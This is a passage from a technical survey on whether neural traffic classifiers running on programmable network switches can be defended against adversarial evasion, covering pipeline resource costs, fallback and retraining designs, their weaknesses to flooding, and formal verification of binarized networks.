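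Lin and colleagues could have filled part of the gap by including BoS, a neural network designed for programmable switches, in their byte-scrambling test. They ran BoS as software for their accuracy comparison, but in the byte-scrambling test they compared Nepco only with Transformers that are too slow for the card.

Nobody has tested a defended neural classifier in the data plane against an attacker who keeps adapting to the defence. Da Dalt and Perrig ran such a test, but only on non-neural detectors of very large flows.

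The tests also leave out much of what makes a switch different from a server, such as flows that share one set of counters.

The missing experiment would not be hard, at least for a model that reads only headers. A researcher with the weights of Qin and colleagues' header model could take a sample of malicious packets and try every setting of the roughly 27 bits that a lone sender controls in each. This would give the exact share of packets that can be disguised and rule out the possibility of a better attack. Sending a few hundred of the disguised packets through a used Tofino switch would then show whether the hardware gives the same answers as the calculation.

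## Whether the hardware leaves room for a defence

A defence that runs on a switch has to share the pipeline with the neural network it protects and with ordinary forwarding. Siracusano and Bifulco's small example network would take 30 of the 32 stages on their model chip. The remaining two are barely enough to look up where a packet should go, and not enough to also check whether someone has tampered with it.

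### Where the stages go

Many real chips have fewer stages than that. *Brain-on-Switch* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a pipeline in the first Tofino has 12 stages and 120 megabits of ordinary memory (SRAM). It also reports that a single popcount over 128 bits takes 14 stages, which is more than the pipeline has. That figure agrees with N2Net's two stages per level of the tree. A layer with 128 inputs and 64 neurons needs 64 of these popcounts. By N2Net's figures, 16 such neurons can run in parallel in 18 stages, so the layer would take four rounds, or 72 stages. A packet would have to go through the first Tofino at least six times.

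The weights of that layer take up only 8,192 bits, less than a hundredth of a percent of the memory, and a BNN runs out of stages long before it fills the memory.

Siracusano and colleagues hit a similar limit when they generated N3IC from P4 code for the NetFPGA board. This version ran networks with layers of 32, 16 and 2 neurons, but a layer of 128 neurons didn't fit. Even the small network took an extra 22% of the chip's logic and memory. A circuit designed for BNNs needed only about 1% extra and could also run the larger network. The P4 version also stored its weights as constants in the program, so an operator couldn't load new ones while the card was running, which rules out any defence that depends on frequent retraining.

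Later systems found more room in four different ways.

Brain-on-Switch keeps the activations binary but gives the weights full precision. It can do this because the switch looks up each layer's output in a table, as Paolini and colleagues do for whole networks, instead of computing with the weights. The layers have to be narrow to keep the tables small, and the network's memory of earlier packets is only 5 to 9 bits wide. The model runs on packet lengths and gaps from eight packets at a time, moving forward by one packet between runs.

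Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Quark*, ran a convolutional network on a Tofino by removing most of the network's channels, cutting the weights to 7 bits and sending the packet back through the pipeline 102 times. An inference took 42.66 microseconds on average, and accuracy on botnet traffic was 97.3%.

*Pegasus* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) splits the input into short pieces, looks up each piece in a table and adds the results. To keep the tables small, it groups similar inputs and stores one answer per group. For example, it might treat the pair (3, 7) as (2, 7.5), the centre of its group. On a Tofino 2, which has 20 stages, the largest model takes a 3,840-bit input and is 6,083 kilobits in size, about 250 times the size of the N3IC model it was compared with.

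*FENIX* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) moves the neural network off the switch chip and onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Its circuit board connects the FPGA directly to a Tofino 2 switch chip. The switch collects the features and the FPGA runs the network, in 1.2 microseconds on average.

| System | Chip | How it makes room | Switch memory used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-on-Switch | Tofino 1 | Stores each layer as a table | 18–23% |
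| Quark | Tofino 1 | Shrinks the network and reuses the pipeline | 24% |
| Pegasus, largest model | Tofino 2 | Stores one answer per group of similar inputs | 7% |
| FENIX | Tofino 2 and FPGA | Runs the network on the FPGA | 13% |

All four leave most of the switch's memory free. Stages are scarcer. Brain-on-Switch uses all 12 on its chip, and FENIX uses 9 of 20. Yan and colleagues note that other functions can share those stages if they don't depend on the classifier. A defence usually needs its own stages because it has to change the classifier's input beforehand or check its output afterwards.

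None of the four papers reports a test with adversarial examples. A bigger model might be more robust, but it can also let the attacker control more of the input. The largest Pegasus model reads 60 raw bytes from each packet, and a sender can choose many more of those bits than the roughly 27 in Qin and colleagues' header model.

### What a defence costs inside the pipeline

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data. It takes no extra stages, memory or time on the switch, because it changes only the values of the weights. But it is hard for a tiny model to fit the disguised traffic as well as the ordinary traffic. In Jin and Apostolaki's tests, the weakest classifiers lost the most accuracy from such training. Switch models are often inaccurate already, so they have little accuracy to lose. In Yan and colleagues' software simulation of N3IC, for example, its binary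 network had an F1 score of only about 0.54 on botnet traffic, against 0.97 for Brain-on-Switch.

An ensemble uses roughly as many resources as its members put together. *Binocular* (Geraci, Pappone and colleagues, 2026) runs a BNN on a simulated Tofino. Its smallest model sends a packet back through the pipeline 25 times, takes under 3 microseconds and uses 5.3% of the memory. Three such models would need 75 extra passes, which is still fewer than Quark makes, and would take about 9 microseconds and at most 16% of the memory.

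Those passes use up capacity that other packets need. If one packet in 100 triggers an inference, 25 extra passes increase the pipeline's load by 25%, and 75 increase it by 75%. Picking one model at random for each flow, as Ganesan and Sarac's ensemble does, requires enough memory to store all the models but only enough time to run one. FENIX has more space for an ensemble. Its convolutional network uses 38% of the FPGA's main logic and its recurrent network uses 26%, so both should fit together. Whether that would help depends on how often both networks misclassify the same altered flow.

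A switch could check whether a flow's features are consistent with each other, but this would not catch a disguised attack, because features computed correctly from real packets are always consistent. The check would only catch impossible records, which an outsider can't submit.

Keeping junk packets out of the counters would help more. The switch can check some header fields with few resources, but the checksum that would expose NetWarden's fake packets covers the payload. Checks that compare a packet with earlier ones also need memory for every flow. An extra 32 bits for each of a million flows takes 32 megabits, more than a quarter of the memory in a first-generation Tofino pipeline.

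Meier and colleagues suggest two other ways to improve the input: combining many independent signals, and sending probes to verify what the traffic seems to show. They explain that both are hard, because it is hard to be sure an attacker can't manipulate two signals at once, and waiting for a probe defeats the purpose of deciding in the data plane. A probe across the Internet takes milliseconds, while the models above need microseconds.

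Coarser inputs are the one defence that could save resources. Coutinho and colleagues found fewer adversarial examples when each pixel had fewer thresholds. N3IC's anomaly detector has 20 features in 256 bits, and using three thresholds per feature would reduce the input to 60 bits. By N2Net's figures, a layer with a 64-bit input takes 16 stages and runs 32 neurons at once, compared with 20 stages and eight neurons for a 256-bit input. The switch would need table lookups to convert the features, and the model would probably lose some accuracy.

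Generating random numbers takes little hardware, and FENIX already draws one in the switch for each packet to decide which features to send to the FPGA. Holding several models to choose from takes much more. A controller could instead load a different set of weights every few minutes, which uses no extra stages. NetMasquerade needed about an hour to learn a detector, so changing the weights this often would interrupt it unless the same disguise worked on most of the models. Meier and colleagues list hiding or varying the decision rule among their countermeasures, but prefer the others because this one relies on obscurity.

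Authentication would stop an attacker from adding forged packets to someone else's flow. Meier and colleagues object that it would require changes to widely used protocols, and that programmable data planes lacked the cryptographic operations for it. Storing a 128-bit key for each of a million senders would also take 128 megabits of memory, more than a pipeline in the first Tofino has. Even with enough memory, authentication would only verify who sent a packet, so a hijacked computer in a botnet would still authenticate its attack traffic correctly.

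### Help from outside the pipeline

Since the data plane has so little room, Meier and colleagues propose putting the main safeguard in a supervisor that runs outside it. The data-plane program, which they compare to a driver, reports its current state, such as its estimate of network congestion. The supervisor checks this against a model of plausible states, estimates the risk that someone is feeding the program false signals, and sends back the range of actions the program may take next. The program can act immediately within that range, but it loses its speed if it has to wait for approval each time.

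They did not build this system. Pathak and colleagues' control-plane detector for fake link failures comes close to it.

For a traffic classifier, a supervisor would probably be better at limiting false alarms than at preventing evasion. It could stop the switch from dropping more than a set share of the flows to one server, which would hinder an attacker who tries to get innocent users blocked. But if the classifier labels a single disguised flow benign, the overall state still looks normal.

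The switch can also send difficult cases to a better model. In Brain-on-Switch, the network gives each class a probability for every window of eight packets, and the switch adds these up. The confidence is the leading class's average probability, so a total of 5.5 after ten windows gives 0.55. When too many packets in a flow fall below a set confidence, the switch sends the rest of the flow to a server that runs a transformer. Yan and colleagues chose the threshold so that at most 5% of flows would go to the server, and accuracy on all four of their tasks improved as that share rose from 0 to 5%.

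BINOCULAR uses uncertain cases to improve the switch's own model. The switch labels every flow itself but also sends the features of uncertain flows to the control plane, up to a maximum rate. A larger full-precision network, the teacher, labels these flows. Once enough have arrived, or after a set time, the controller retrains the BNN on the old training data plus recent flows, 60% of them uncertain and 40% random. It installs the new weights only if they do well on separate test data.

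Geraci and colleagues trained BINOCULAR on one dataset of attack traffic and gradually mixed in another, until the second made up 40% of the flows. The table gives F1 scores for the three sizes of BNN. The last two columns show how much of the lost score retraining recovered, first with uncertain cases included and then with random flows only.

| Model | Before the shift | After the shift | After retraining | Loss recovered | Random flows only |
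|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.948 | 0.853 | 0.907 | 57% | 48% |
| Dense | 0.961 | 0.861 | 0.925 | 64% | 51% |
| Wide | 0.951 | 0.825 | 0.919 | 75% | 52% |

Geraci and colleagues report that BINOCULAR recovers over 70% of the lost F1, but only the Wide model reaches that figure. Retraining on the uncertain cases clearly helps, although retraining on random flows already recovers about half of the loss. The experiment covers traffic that changes naturally, without an attacker trying to mislead the model.

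### Confident mistakes and floods

Nobody has tested either system against an attacker, but the designs make two problems likely.

The first is an adversarial example that the model misclassifies with high confidence, which neither system would select for a second check. Suppose the last neuron of a BNN reads 21 bits and labels a flow benign when at least 11 of them match its weights, and the switch exports any benign flow with fewer than 14 matches. An attacker who stops at 11 matches gets caught, but one who knows the weights can search for a change that produces 14.

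The extra requirement makes the search harder because a sender controls so few bits. There may be a combination of those bits that reaches 11 matches but none that reaches 14.

One of BINOCULAR's two confidence measures, the share of neurons in the second-to-last layer that output +1, looks weak even without an attacker. An output of −1 can be just as strong a sign of one class or the other, so a flow that the network recognises clearly could still score low. The other measure, the distance from the final threshold, avoids this problem.

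The random flows in BINOCULAR's retraining data could still include one that the BNN confidently misclassified, but they rarely would. If one flow in 10,000 is a disguised attack, a random sample of 400 has about a 4% chance of including one. The teacher then has to label it correctly. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, and if the teacher mislabels the flow too, retraining trains the BNN on the wrong answer.

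The second problem is that an attacker could produce uncertain flows on purpose. BINOCULAR protects its control plane by limiting exports and sampling at random once the limit is reached. Suppose the limit is 1,000 flows a second and ordinary traffic produces 500 uncertain ones. If an attacker adds 49,500 more, each flow has a 2% chance of export, so only about ten ordinary flows a second are exported. The attacker can't choose the labels, but does choose most of the difficult cases that the BNN learns from. The check on separate test data would stop an update that made the model much worse on ordinary traffic, but not necessarily one that made it misclassify only a narrow range of flows.

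In Brain-on-Switch, flooding could affect the users' traffic directly. Yan and colleagues set the 5% threshold from their training data, so it limits how much ordinary traffic goes to the server but doesn't limit a sender who deliberately makes flows ambiguous. At their normal load of 2,000 new flows a second, the server would receive at most about 100 of them. In their tests, the longest delay stayed under two seconds when the server had fewer than 4,096 flows at once, a number that an attacker with a botnet could exceed.

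An attacker could also weaken Brain-on-Switch with less effort by opening enough flows to fill its memory. When the switch has no space to track a new flow, it falls back on a decision tree that classifies each packet separately. This tree scored only 0.327 on the botnet dataset, so the attacker could then send the real attack past it.

FENIX should cope better because its second model, which runs on an FPGA, is so fast. Gao and colleagues give an example with 1,000 flows and an FPGA that handles 75 million inputs a second, enough to check each flow about every 13 microseconds. With a million flows, the interval would be 13 milliseconds. A decision tree in the switch classifies packets until the FPGA returns a result, so the tree alone might classify the packets of a short attack.

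### Testing every input

An operator could also look for adversarial examples before installing a model. Siracusano and Bifulco's example network reads 32 bits, so it has 2³² possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. A switch that processes 960 million packets a second could test them all in

4,294,967,296 / 960,000,000 ≈ 4.5 seconds.

The operator can also run this test without a switch. Siracusano and colleagues measured about 400 nanoseconds to run a network of under 50 neurons on one processor core. At that speed the same test would take about half an hour. It produces a complete list of the model's answers, so a cleverer search could not find anything else.

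The method soon takes too long to be practical as inputs get longer, because each extra bit doubles the time. At the switch's speed, 48 bits would take 3.4 days and 64 bits about 600 years. The 120 bits of Qin and colleagues' header model would take around 44 billion billion years.

To learn what a lone sender can do, an operator only has to test the roughly 134 million versions of a malicious packet that the sender can produce. A model that ran in a single pass at 960 million packets a second could classify them all in 0.14 seconds. The operator could then use the worst version of every malicious packet in the training data for adversarial training.

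### What a solver can prove

For longer inputs, a solver can rule out large groups of inputs without trying each one. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe each neuron by a rule: its output is 1 exactly when at least k of its inputs match its weights. Joined together, the rules for all the neurons form one large logical formula. They call a network ε-robust at an input x if there is no x′ for which

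x and x′ differ in at most ε bits, and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The solver searches for an x′ that satisfies the neuron rules and both of these conditions. Any such x′ is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that none exists, the network is robust at x for that number of flips.

The eight-input neuron from the earlier examples shows how such a proof works. The input 10110010 matches the weights in five positions, and the neuron outputs 1 when at least four match. With ε = 1, at least four matches remain, but an output of 0 requires three or fewer. This contradiction rules out all eight possible flips at once. With ε = 2 there is no contradiction, and the solver would return an input such as 00100010, which flips positions 1 and 4.

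Solvers can have bugs, and Yang and colleagues note that tools in the annual competition for neural network verification have repeatedly given wrong answers. So their solver records the steps of its proof, and a separate, formally verified program checks them. On a set of benchmark BNNs, they obtained checked proofs for 99% of the queries in which no adversarial example existed, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. They also found a bug in their own solver while building the system.

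They also count adversarial examples approximately, with checked results for 86% of queries, compared with 4% before. A count may be more useful to an operator than a yes-or-no answer, since most networks have some adversarial examples. Random guessing works well for an attacker if one in a hundred versions of a malicious packet gets through, but is hardly practical if only one in ten million does.

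Size should not be a great obstacle for switch models. Yang and colleagues say that earlier logical methods worked only on BNNs with hundreds of neurons, and that building the neuron rules into the solver extends this to thousands. N3IC's anomaly detector has 50 neurons, and BINOCULAR's models have 121 to 177. Speed is not guaranteed, though, because a BNN can encode difficult logic puzzles, and every known method takes exponentially long on some of them.

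### From bits to traffic

Proving that a model is robust to flipped bits does little to show whether a sender can fool it. One extra packet can flip all eight bits of a counter, so a model could be robust to seven flips and still be fooled by that packet. A proof may also fail because of a change that no sender can make, such as a different destination address.

For a header model, the operator can fix this by changing the conditions given to the solver, which accepts any property that can be written as a logical formula. The formula could hold the destination fixed, leave the source port free and allow the packet length only to stay the same or increase, instead of limiting the number of flips. That would describe D(x), the set of changes that are practical for the attacker, much more accurately.

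Flow features are harder to check, because the formula would also have to describe how each packet changes the counters. Meier and colleagues note that verifying programs that remember earlier packets is undecidable in general, so no method can settle every case. Existing tools for P4 programs mostly analyse one packet at a time. An operator could check flows up to a fixed length, but the formula would be much larger.

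The proof must also hold for the program that actually runs. Brain-on-Switch's tables give the same answers as its trained layers, so a proof about one holds for the other. Pegasus replaces each input with the centre of its group, so its answers can differ from those of the original network, and the solver would have to work on the tables.

Each time the model is retrained, the new weights need a new proof. At the 27 seconds per input that Khalil and colleagues' solver needed for a small network, checking 1,000 sample flows would take seven and a half hours on one machine, although many machines could share the work. A controller that updates the model every few minutes would have to check fewer samples or install unverified weights.

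BARS (2023), a framework for certifying neural traffic classifiers, uses randomized smoothing instead of the solver. It adds random noise to a flow's features many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes the most common label. The larger the majority, the more the features can change before the label can change. In standard randomized smoothing, if 99% of the copies get the same label and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 bytes, no change of less than about 23 bytes can alter the result. BARS adapts the noise to each feature because the same amount would not suit both a packet count and a delay in microseconds.

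The guarantee applies to the majority vote, so the switch would have to take that vote for every flow. With 1,000 noisy copies, BINOCULAR's smallest model would need 25,000 extra passes through the pipeline and about 3 milliseconds per flow. Paolini and colleagues' simplest design could avoid this extra work. Its table for two 8-bit features has 65,536 entries, so an operator could compute the majority label for each entry beforehand. This would require about 66 million runs of the network, which would take under half a minute at 400 nanoseconds each, and the finished table would be no larger or slower than before. The guarantee would still cover only changes to the two feature values, and the operator would have to work out separately how far a sender's packets can move them.
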